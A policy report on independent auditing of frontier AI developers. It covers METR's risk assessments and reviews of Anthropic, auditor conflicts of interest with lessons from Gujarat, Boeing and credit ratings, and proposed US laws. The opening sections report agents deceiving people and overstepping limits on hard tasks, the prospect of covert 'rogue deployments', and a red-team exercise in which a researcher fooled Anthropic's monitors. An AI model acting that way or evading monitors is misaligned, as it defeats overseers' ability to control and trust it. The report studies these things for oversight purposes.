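METR tried a company-level approach in its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written partly for its donors, summarises the work and calls it the most rigorous assessment so far of catastrophic risks from AI development.

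METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that keeps running without human knowledge or permission. It divided this into three questions: what the agents could do, whether they would try to do harm, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them.

METR measured the agents' ability with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. It also asked the companies how they used agents in their work. Agents could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do.

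The evidence on agents' motives came partly from incidents, including some that the companies had reported to METR privately. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish or appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

In an unusual test of Anthropic's safeguards, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside the company playing a misbehaving AI and trying to get past the software that monitors its AI agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes. AI models do much of their thinking on hard tasks in written text that monitors can read, so METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models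 to evade the monitors.

METR found it plausible that internal agents had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

These findings are useful to a government, and tests of the models on sale could not have supported them. But they still depend partly on trust. Monitoring written reasoning works only if the reasoning is honest, and METR relied on it partly because the companies said they had not intentionally trained it to look legible. The experiment with the monitors also took place at only one of the four companies.

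METR wrote a private report for each company as well as the public one. The companies could decide which pieces of their non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control over its conclusions, according to posts by METR reproduced in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR thinks repeating such assessments regularly is a more promising way to study misalignment than assessing each model when it goes on sale.

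### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The October 2026 review was much smaller. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They did not have the employee-like access that Anthropic announced that month. Because they relied on the company's document rather than on tests of the models, they had less evidence than a typical AAL-1 audit provides.

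Anthropic argued that its models probably had little ability to do harm covertly, that the misalignment it knew about was unlikely to cause much damage, and that the models were very unlikely to be severely misaligned in ways it had not noticed. It also argued that monitoring and other controls would probably limit the harm if a model did try to cause a catastrophe.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they lacked confidence that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring looked weaker than the public evidence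 suggested.

The reason for the low rating matters to a regulator as much as the rating itself, because limits on capability may disappear with the next model while good safeguards might continue to work. Someone who read only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss that reason. The review also shows that a few people working from a single document can produce something useful, as long as they see the unredacted text and can publish their doubts.

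Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues state that they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks, though they did make small changes to wording and method in response to its comments. If Anthropic had vetoed the review, readers might never have known that it existed.

### Trade secrets and security

Developers have good reasons to worry about giving auditors access. Model weights and training methods are very valuable, and an auditor who works for several companies could pass one client's ideas to another, even by accident. Privacy law or export controls also cover some information, and may prevent a company from showing it to foreign staff.

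Attackers can target auditors too. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public AI models and spent a substantial amount of METR's credits, as METR (2026) disclosed in August. In May attackers probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information either time, but it considered both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

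Auditors can work at the developer's offices, on its equipment, so that the most sensitive files never leave. The journalist Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, desks and nearly the same access as its own risk team. Working on site makes leaks less likely, but it could let the company see which files the auditors open and which tests they run. A developer that knew the tests could train its next model to pass them. Auditors who spend months alongside a company's staff may also come to share their views.

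Another solution is a "clean room", an isolated place or computer system where auditors can examine information but not take it away. Companies already use clean rooms before mergers, when a buyer needs to inspect a competitor's books. For AI models, a *secure enclave* inside a computer chip can similarly let an auditor run tests without seeing the weights or revealing the tests to the developer. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried this with software from OpenMined, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. Until this method works on full-size models, auditors will probably have to rely mostly on supervised access and confidentiality agreements.

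Redaction protects secrets at the end of the process but can make an audit harder to check, as METR's November 2026 assessment shows. Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, training measurements and time with its researchers from 12 August to 29 October. According to Brinsa, it then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up their own research. For people who worry that AI is advancing too fast, the second concern is also a safety reason for secrecy.

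A *redaction statement* gives readers some protection when a developer removes material. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on what was missing. Readers could see where there were gaps, but METR said they had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

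Letting an outsider see the full evidence still made a difference. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", but in the private version of its report it considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but told the public that the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A government could further reduce the drawbacks of secrecy by having its own cleared staff read the redacted evidence. They could then check METR's reasoning without publishing Anthropic's methods.

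### Too few auditors

The field of frontier AI auditing is clearly small, though there seems to be no published count of people qualified to do it. In 2026, METR carried out the four-company assessment and several reviews of Anthropic's reports, and helped investigate an incident at OpenAI. Anthropic also uses SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. It is in early talks with other organisations. If METR makes a mistake, there may be nobody else with enough access to notice.

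Money may be less of a problem for the best-known groups than for government offices. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs between $300,000 and $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit about $1 million or more. Audits at the two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. At those prices, AAL-1 audits of 30 new models would cost $9 million to $18 million, roughly CAISI's whole annual budget. AAL-2 audits of five leading developers would start at about $5 million.

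An audit team needs experts in AI testing, computer security and company management, and for some risks it also needs biologists or chemists. These people are hard to find because auditors compete for them with developers and government offices. Recruits who have worked for a developer may also have conflicts of interest, such as shares in the company or friends who work there.

Suppose each of five leading developers had a permanent team of six auditors, the size of METR's team at Anthropic, and each auditor worked 44 weeks a year. That would take 30 people and 5 × 6 × 44 = 1,320 staff-weeks a year, three-quarters of what the invented example regulator's 40 technical staff can do. These teams would probably cover only the risks that METR studies, so auditing biology and information security risks would need more people.

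Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could hire specialists for parts of the work, so no firm would need every skill. They also propose an accreditation programme with several grades, which would let new firms start with simpler audits. This might bring in more auditors, but it would take time, and certifying them too quickly could produce firms that follow a checklist without understanding the systems they approve.

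AI can do some of the reading. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts with an automated filter, which picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. At one transcript a minute, a person would need about 3,800 forty-hour weeks to read those 9.2 million, more than twice what the example regulator's staff can work in a year. But Claude was checking records of Claude's own behaviour, and a model might overlook a fault that it shares. An auditor using this method would need to read a sample itself or have another company's model review the transcripts too.

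## Keeping auditors honest: who picks them, who pays them, who checks them

In most industries, a company chooses its own auditor, agrees the fee and pays it, and decides whether to hire the auditor again. This creates a conflict of interest, because the public relies on the auditor to report problems, but the auditor's income depends on a client that would rather it reported none. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that in every market they knew of, the audited company hired the auditor directly.

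Frontier AI has started out the same way. Outside assessors are funded by donations and by payments from developers, according to Brundage and colleagues. Developers take part voluntarily, which gives them leverage over the terms. Donations solve only part of the problem, because a donor-funded auditor such as METR still needs a developer's permission to see the next model, and may hesitate to publish something that would make the developer refuse.

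### How auditors become lenient without a bribe

Audits involve many judgment calls. Suppose a model's safeguards fail in 6 of 200 attempts to get dangerous help from it. An auditor could defensibly call this a serious weakness or a low failure rate. Someone who has worked alongside the company's engineers for months and hopes to return next year will tend to prefer the milder description, even without intending to mislead. Max Bazerman and colleagues, whose work Duflo and colleagues cite, think it is psychologically impossible for auditors to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

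Auditing can also become more lenient even if no individual auditor does. Companies rehire lenient auditors and drop strict ones, so after a few years the lenient ones have most of the business. Price competition makes this worse. A client that only wants a document to file will hire the cheapest auditor, and the cheapest way to do an audit is to leave out tests.

Professional rules can help. Brundage and colleagues recommend that an auditor's fee never depend on its findings, that lead auditors own no shares in the company they audit, and that people who move between developers and auditors observe a cooling-off period. They also want auditors to avoid relying heavily on one client. Other industries typically cap any one client's share at 10 or 15 percent of a firm's annual fees, but that is hard to meet in a field with about five leading developers. An auditor that worked only for those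 five, at equal fees, would get 20 percent of its income from each.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to remove the conflict comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India that has required outside pollution audits since 1996. Under the original rules, a factory hired an audit firm, whose staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and waste water, and reported to the factory and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The rules looked strict, requiring audit teams to have science or engineering degrees and a new certificate every two years. Firms could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row and could lose their certificate for filing inaccurate reports.

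In practice nobody trusted the reports. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, although a proper one cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the study. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. Manufacturers went to court to abolish the scheme, complaining that the board never acted on the reports. In 2010 the Gujarat High Court kept the scheme and ordered the board to use the reports (Harvard Kennedy School teaching case, 2016).

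Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to test a different system in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. From 473 small and medium-sized factories that had to submit audits by private firms, they randomly chose 233 for the new system and left 240 under the old one. The experiment covered the 2009 and 2010 audit years. The new system made four changes.

1. Assignment. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to use it.
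2. Payment. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover real measurements and a modest profit.
3. Back-checks. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the auditor. Auditors knew the odds but not which factories the colleges would visit.
4. Accuracy pay. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

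Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise back-checks at a sample of factories under the old system. For soot and other airborne particles, the old auditors had put 73 percent of factories just under the legal limit, at between 75 and 100 percent of it. The back-checks found only 19 percent in that range and 59 percent above the limit. The auditors had cheated, apparently by writing down numbers low enough to pass but not low enough to look odd.

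Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent, though auditors still reported too many factories as just under the limit for particles. Of the 34 audit firms active in 2010, 15 worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the factories under the new rules, so better firms joining the new system can't explain the improvement. The improvement also counts against Bazerman's pessimism, though these auditors spent only about three days a year with each client and had less chance to grow close to it than an auditor with a desk at an AI company.

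About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that factories under the new system polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). J-PAL, a research network that several of the researchers belong to, puts the fall at 28 percent in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Part of the difference came from some very dirty factories under the old system, and the estimate dropped to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme readings.

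Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories, while the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The board's penalties probably explain this, because a factory slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit. The board threatened to close factories or cut off their electricity in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

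The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so its results don't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. The experiment also lasted only two years, and back-checkers might eventually start colluding with auditors. Even so, the reform seems to have been cheap. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 per factory and benefits of $7,300.

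Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors statewide in 2015, using software so that neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits whom. Factories pay a fixed price, according to J-PAL. India's national audit rules also provide for random assignment. They took effect on 29 August 2025, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* explains that the rules supplement the government's own monitoring.

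### What carries over to AI

A factory is much easier to measure than an AI model. In Gujarat, auditors and back-checkers measured the same chimney with the same technology, against a legal limit of 150 milligrams of particles per cubic metre. AI has no agreed measurement of this kind. Two honest teams can get different scores from the same model if they set up the test differently. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there are also no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for judging what auditors find.

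Some parts of an AI audit are easy to check. A regulator can find out whether the auditor ran the tests listed in its report, whether the scores match the saved transcripts, and whether the tested model was the one on sale. It can also rerun automated tests if the developer has kept an exact copy of the model and the auditor has recorded the settings it used. A conclusion such as "the risk is low" is harder to check, because a second team can only judge whether the evidence supports it. Auditors could prevent some disputes through *pre-registration*, writing down their questions, measures and criteria before they see any results.

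Random assignment would need some changes to work for frontier AI. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms that could all do the same job, but frontier AI has a handful of specialised ones, so a lottery might send biologists to examine a company's computer security. A regulator could instead choose among the auditors qualified for each kind of risk, as long as the developer has no say. It would also want longer assignments. Duflo and colleagues suggest periods of more than a year where auditors must invest a lot in learning about a client, and a developer's systems surely take longer to learn than a textile plant.

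Paying auditors centrally should be easier than it was in Gujarat, because the regulator would collect from only a few companies, most of them rich. The accuracy bonus is the hardest part to copy. Without an agreed measurement to check audits against, the regulator could only reward auditors for agreeing with its own staff, who might be wrong, and auditors would learn to guess what the staff wanted to hear.

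Gujarat's regulator could also shut down a factory. CAISI and AISI have no such power over a developer, so an honest audit for either office could change the developer's behavior only through publicity, worried customers or the developer's own caution.

### Boeing's employees checked the 737 MAX

Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software called MCAS pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft as safe in 2017, but Boeing employees had done most of the checking on the agency's behalf.

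US law allows the FAA to delegate such work, and the agency has done so for more than 50 years. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks for the MAX to Boeing, and by November 2016 Boeing had 79 of 91, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. An FAA office of 45 people, including 24 engineers, supervised about 1,500 Boeing employees who acted as the FAA's representatives.

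Several of these representatives knew that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and had considered the result "catastrophic". None told the FAA, because no rule specifically required it. Under an earlier system, individual engineers had dealt directly with a contact at the FAA. A reorganisation put Boeing's managers between the representatives and the FAA's experts, partly to reduce the number of enquiries those experts received. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives who replied said they perceived undue pressure.

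The Department of Transportation's inspector general later reached a similar conclusion, finding that the way Boeing organised its representatives did not ensure they were adequately independent. It also found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. But it found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, so better compliance with the existing rules would not have solved the problem.

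Communication failed between the people who checked the aircraft and the regulator they represented. The checkers had the expertise and some of the evidence, but they worked for Boeing, reported through it and had no clear duty to pass on bad news. AI auditors should therefore have a direct line to the regulator and a duty to report serious dangers even when the developer has broken no rule.

US airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, when the FAA relied heavily on manufacturers' employees, so delegation had not always failed. But the FAA had intended to delegate familiar, low-risk designs and keep new or safety-critical ones for its own staff. MCAS was both new and safety-critical, and much of what an AI auditor examines is also new.

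### Banks paid for their own credit ratings

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages and other loans into securities and paid credit rating agencies to grade their safety. In 2011 the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, created by Congress, concluded that the agencies' failures were essential to the crisis. It listed pressure from the financial firms that paid for the ratings as one of the causes of those failures.

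Duflo and colleagues summarise two studies that help separate the effect of business pressure from ordinary mistakes. Griffin and Tang studied one credit rating agency where one team issued ratings and had to consider business, while another monitored the ratings afterwards. The monitoring team was more accurate, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted which securities the agency would later downgrade. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

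The problem here was how the agencies were paid. At least one agency had people who could judge the risks better, but they did not issue the ratings that customers bought. Reputation did not solve the problem either. A well-known auditor has more to lose from a scandal, and Duflo and colleagues think auditors have better reasons to do good work in markets with few auditors, but recent US history suggests to them that this is not enough without regulatory oversight. That is a warning for AI, where a few well-known auditors do most of the auditing and many people trust them because of their names.

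### When honesty pays

A simple calculation shows how often a regulator must check auditors, and how severely it must punish them. Suppose an auditor finds a serious fault and considers leaving it out of its report. Let:

- *q* be the share of audits that the regulator back-checks, chosen at random
- *d* be the chance that a back-check finds the hidden fault
- *P* be the penalty if it does
- *G* be the auditor's gain from hiding the fault, such as future contracts with a grateful developer

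The auditor gets *G* either way. It pays *P* only if the regulator picks that audit and then finds the fault, which happens with probability *q × d*. The expected penalty is therefore *q × d × P*, and an auditor that cares only about money reports truthfully if

*q × d × P > G*, or equivalently *P > G ÷ (q × d)*.

In an invented case, the regulator back-checks one audit in ten, a back-check finds a hidden fault eight times in ten, and hiding the fault is worth $2 million. The chance of getting caught is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the penalty must exceed $2 million ÷ 0.08 = $25 million to make hiding the fault unprofitable on average. The table changes one assumption at a time.

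| Assumption | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| Starting case: *q* = 0.1, *d* = 0.8, *G* = $2 million | $25 million |
| The regulator back-checks one audit in five | $12.5 million |
| A back-check finds the fault only four times in ten | $50 million |
| Hiding the fault is worth $4 million | $50 million |
| Hiding the fault is worth only $200,000 | $2.5 million |

The last row represents a system like Gujarat's, in which the regulator assigns auditors and a central fund pays them. A developer then can't reward a lenient auditor with future contracts, so most of the auditor's gain from leniency disappears. Some would remain, because the developer could still offer jobs to the auditor's staff or pay the firm for other work.

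A small auditor could not pay a $25 million fine, which equals the total fees for 42 to 83 of the most basic audits at the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate. A firm that owns only $3 million can lose no more than that, however large the fine. Its expected loss is 0.08 × $3 million = $240,000, far below the $2 million it could gain. Insurance would not solve this, since insurers usually refuse to cover deliberate fraud, and if they did cover it, they would pay the fine instead of the auditor.

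The main threat therefore has to be loss of the licence to audit, which would cost a firm all its future profits. Those profits can be worth much more than its bank balance. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, a firm that expects to earn $2.5 million a year indefinitely would lose $25 million. A firm that earned only $1 million a year would lose $10 million, and the regulator would have to back-check more than a quarter of its audits to deter it. Regulators should check small firms more often, and fees should be high enough to make a licence worth keeping. Bans must also apply to the people responsible, or they could close the firm and open another.

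Such a severe penalty can hurt honest auditors too. Suppose one back-check in 20 wrongly blamed an honest auditor. With a $25 million penalty, the expected cost would be 0.1 × 0.05 × $25 million = $125,000 per audit, at least a fifth of the fee for a basic audit. Good firms might leave the business, or fill their reports with warnings to protect themselves. A regulator should therefore revoke a licence only for falsified or hidden evidence, and treat an honest difference in test results as a reason to compare methods.

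The calculation also assumes that auditors know they are hiding something, so it has little bearing on those who sincerely come to see a client's problems as minor. Back-checks can still help in such cases by showing, over several years, that a firm's conclusions are nearly always milder than those of the people who repeat its work.

### What it costs to check the auditors

The regulator in the invented example has 1,760 staff-weeks a year, slightly too few to test all 30 new models itself. If licensed auditors examined the models instead, the regulator would only have to check the auditors. Two people could spend a week comparing each report's claims with the logs and other evidence, and the regulator could repeat three of the 30 audits in full, at 60 staff-weeks each.

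| Task | Staff-weeks |
|---|---|
| Desk review of 30 audits, at 2 staff-weeks each | 60 |
| Full repeat of 3 audits, at 60 staff-weeks each | 180 |
| Total | 240 |

Checking the auditors' work would take 14 percent of the regulator's staff time and leave 1,520 staff-weeks for everything else. If each audit takes 60 staff-weeks, the audits themselves would require about 41 full-time auditors, and developers would pay for them through fees. The regulator would need between five and six people to check their work, or one for every seven or eight auditors. The FAA's Boeing office had one person for every 33 representatives, and its engineers also had their own certification work.

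Repeating three of the 30 audits makes *q* equal to 0.1, as in the $25 million case. Repeating six instead of three would take another 180 staff-weeks, or about four more people, and would halve the necessary penalty. If a thorough repeat took 200 staff-weeks, three repeats plus the desk reviews would take 660 staff-weeks, more than a third of the office's time. These totals exclude the work of licensing auditors and investigating any that the regulator suspects of fraud.

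Repeating so few audits can deter auditors but is a poor way to find bad audits. If one of the 30 audits hides a fault, the regulator has an 8 percent chance of finding it that year. Even if nine of the 30 were false, about the same share as the false readings in Gujarat, the chance of catching at least one would be a little better than even. The regulator should therefore keep some repeats for audits that look suspicious, such as one that an incident or a whistleblower has called into question. It should choose the others at random so that no auditor can count on escaping a repeat.

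The regulator could also spread the 180 staff-weeks over all 30 audits and repeat a random tenth of each. The odds of catching a single hidden fault would stay the same, because the regulator would check every audit but usually miss the part with the fault. Partial repeats are much better at catching an auditor that invents results throughout its report, since almost any sample would expose it. They would be worse if the staff had to spend weeks setting up each model before testing it.

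### Rotation, pooled fees, liability and public inspection

*Rotation* forces a company to change auditors every few years, so that auditor and client don't become too close. After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission argued for compulsory rotation, but Congress did not adopt it. Gujarat's old system had rotation and still produced mostly worthless reports. An auditor that must leave a client after three years still wants a reputation for leniency to help it win the next one. In AI, rotation would also lose knowledge of a developer's systems that is hard to acquire, and there may be no equally good auditor to take over.

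*Pooled fees* remove the developer's control over payment. Brundage and colleagues discuss several versions, including a levy on the industry, a fund run by the regulator and payment by insurers. They recommend none of them yet, because there is little evidence beyond Gujarat, but they wanted progress toward an alternative by the end of 2026. Stein and colleagues favour a mix of public money and industry fees. Pooling does little if developers still choose their auditors, since a reputation for leniency would still win auditors work. A government that controls the fund could also cut funding to an auditor whose findings embarrass it, which is a realistic worry after the White House's treatment of CAISI.

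An insurer that pays for audits has a reason to want them to be accurate, because it loses money if it underestimates a risk. But it loses only up to the limit of the policy, so it has less reason to pay for a careful study of disasters far beyond that limit, which are the ones governments worry about most.

*Liability* lets people who suffer harm sue an auditor that missed or hid the cause. It needs no extra government staff, and victims may discover faults that a back-check would miss. But a lawsuit usually comes after the harm, and the victims would have to prove that a better audit would have prevented it. A small auditor also could not pay for a large disaster. Liability works better against big accounting or consulting firms, which have more to lose. Heavy liability could drive auditors away from the riskiest models, so Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who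 act in good faith and follow established practice.

*Public inspection* means that a public authority, or a private body under its control, examines the auditors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created such a body for auditors of US public companies. It decides who may audit, investigates firms and sets fines. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a nonprofit whose standards would need government approval. Of the four remedies, only public inspection directly raises the chance of catching a dishonest auditor, and the inspector can take away licences. It works best when the regulator also assigns auditors and fees are pooled, because auditors then have less to gain from hiding a fault.

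In 2017, unions representing the FAA's engineers and inspectors warned that audits after certification were unlikely to find unsafe features, and that fixing aircraft already in service would be expensive. A regulator that repeats an AI audit months after release has the same problem, so it should finish at least some repeat audits before models are released.

Inspectors can become lenient too. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that senior FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own experts in favour of Boeing's business interests. Even when the FAA retested the 737 MAX after the crashes, Boeing inappropriately influenced simulator tests of pilots' reaction times, according to a Senate Commerce Committee staff investigation. An AI regulator could make such leniency harder by publishing which audits it repeated and where its results differed, with trade secrets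 removed, and by recording each time a manager overruled the technical staff.

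## Laws that license or require outside auditors

The threat of losing a licence can deter dishonest auditors only where they need one to work. In September 2026 California created a scheme to recognise AI auditors. Illinois requires developers to hire an AI auditor. Members of Congress have proposed several national systems.

### Regulatory markets

Several of these schemes resemble *regulatory markets*, which the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed in 2019. The government would set a target for outcomes and license private firms to check that companies met it. Each company would have to hire a licensed firm but could choose which one. The firms would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government would revoke the licences of firms whose clients missed the target.

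For example, a government might allow a model to give useful help with a biological weapon no more than once in 10,000 attempts. One licensed firm might have biologists question the model, and another might automate the questioning. Officials would compare the results without having to design either test.

The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* explains why a government might prefer using outside auditors to paying CAISI to run all the tests. Nobody yet knows how much testing is enough to call a system safe, so somebody has to develop the science quickly and redo it as models improve. The best independent work comes from small groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which depend on whatever access they can negotiate. A law could guarantee them access and paying clients.

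But the same gap in the science makes licensing difficult, because officials who don't know what a sufficient test looks like can't easily judge an applicant's tests. An auditor's track record may not help much either, because the disasters that governments fear most are rare. Suppose a careless auditor has two clients, each with a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. The auditor has about a 90 percent chance (0.99¹⁰) of getting through five years without one. A government would therefore have to judge auditors mostly by their methods, which Hadfield and Clark hoped to leave to the market.

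### California's voluntary scheme

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, provides for independent verification organizations (IVOs), outside auditors that the state recognises as qualified to assess AI models. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a public registry of AI auditors. The two legislators had amended the bills in June so that the measures would work together, according to MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026).

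California's Government Operations Agency will run the scheme under SB 813, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. An IVO must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and be independent of the companies it assesses, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. The agency will also convene working groups to help identify safety standards. McNerney's announcement gives no deadline for recognising the first IVO and no grounds for removing one.

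The AB 1405 registry comes with standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity, as CIO Dive reported when Newsom signed the bills. It mainly lets a company that wants an audit find out who offers one and on what terms.

Hiring an IVO is voluntary under SB 813, so a developer that expects a bad result can choose not to. The developers with the fewest problems are the most likely to take part, so California will probably learn less about the companies that worry it most. That could change if insurers or large customers began to insist on an IVO's assessment. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, told CIO Dive that she saw the laws as a first step toward a system with "more required or expected audits".

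A July 2025 version of California's SB 53 would have required developers to have a third party check every year whether they were following their own safety protocols. The requirement would have started only in 2030, to give the new auditing industry time to grow, according to the legislative analysis *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025). The final law does not require these audits.

Bauer-Kahan returned to the idea on 7 December 2026 with AB 1, the ASSURE Act. It would station independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). The speaker of the state Assembly, Robert Rivas, is a co-author, which improves the bill's chances. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through the text in *RTFB* (2026), strongly endorses the bill but thinks the legislature needs to fix some technical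 problems.

### Illinois audits the promise

Illinois's SB 315 already requires an outside audit. The auditor checks whether a developer has complied with its own published safety framework, not how dangerous its models are or whether its safeguards are good enough. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* calls this "relatively modest" but defends it because experts still disagree about how to measure safety. It also predicts that the law will help auditing firms and methods develop across the country.

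A check of this kind can find real misconduct, but its value depends on what the developer promised. The Stern Center points to frameworks with statements like "we may also solicit external expert input". An auditor could never find a company in breach of such a statement, so a developer that wants an easy audit can write more of them. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation describes the same weakness in California's law in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). A company could say that it does essentially nothing about a risk because it considers the risk unimportant, and still comply with the law.

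### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, deals with this weakness by requiring two separate audits. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors, including Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

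The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) places more duties on larger companies. A "large" frontier developer has had revenue of more than $50 million over the past three years and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Such a developer must hire a third party every year to check whether it follows its own safety framework. The auditor needs relevant experience but no licence. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.

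A developer is "very large" if it has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. Besides the yearly compliance audit, it must hire a licensed IVO to assess continuously whether its framework, management and safeguards are adequate. The IVO also examines how the company uses its models internally, and must report at least every six months. It can ask for unredacted records, access to systems and interviews with staff, and its report must describe any important limits on what it could see.

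Precautions count as "adequate" if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that it will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The IVO would therefore have to estimate benefits as well as dangers. A model that might speed up cancer research could pass with weaker safeguards than a less useful model with the same ability to hack power stations. Governments can use clinical trials to weigh the costs and benefits of medicines, but an AI auditor would have little more than the developer's own forecasts of what the model might achieve.

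The bill can also fail to cover dangerous models as training becomes more efficient. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and officials may raise that threshold by regulation but not lower it. If developers learn to build an equally dangerous model with half the computing power, it could fall below the threshold, and only Congress could change the law to cover it.

### Getting and losing a federal licence

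A June draft would have had CAISI license the auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The July bill gives the job to a new official in the Department of Commerce, the Under Secretary for AI Security. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes this change because CAISI could develop methods that government and industry both respect while other officials handle licences and enforcement. This might protect CAISI's researchers from some pressure, but not the licensing official, whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints.

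The Under Secretary would have 180 days after the law passed to write the licensing rules. An applicant would submit a plan that describes its tests, the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors, how it would keep the tests up to date, and how it would get developers to correct problems. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate.

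An IVO must lose its licence if the Under Secretary finds any of the following:

- its plan is materially misleading, or it fails to follow the plan in a way that impairs its work
- it is no longer independent of the industry
- its methods have become obsolete
- it has broken its duties under the law
- models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it identified the problem, recommended a good enough solution and the developer failed to act

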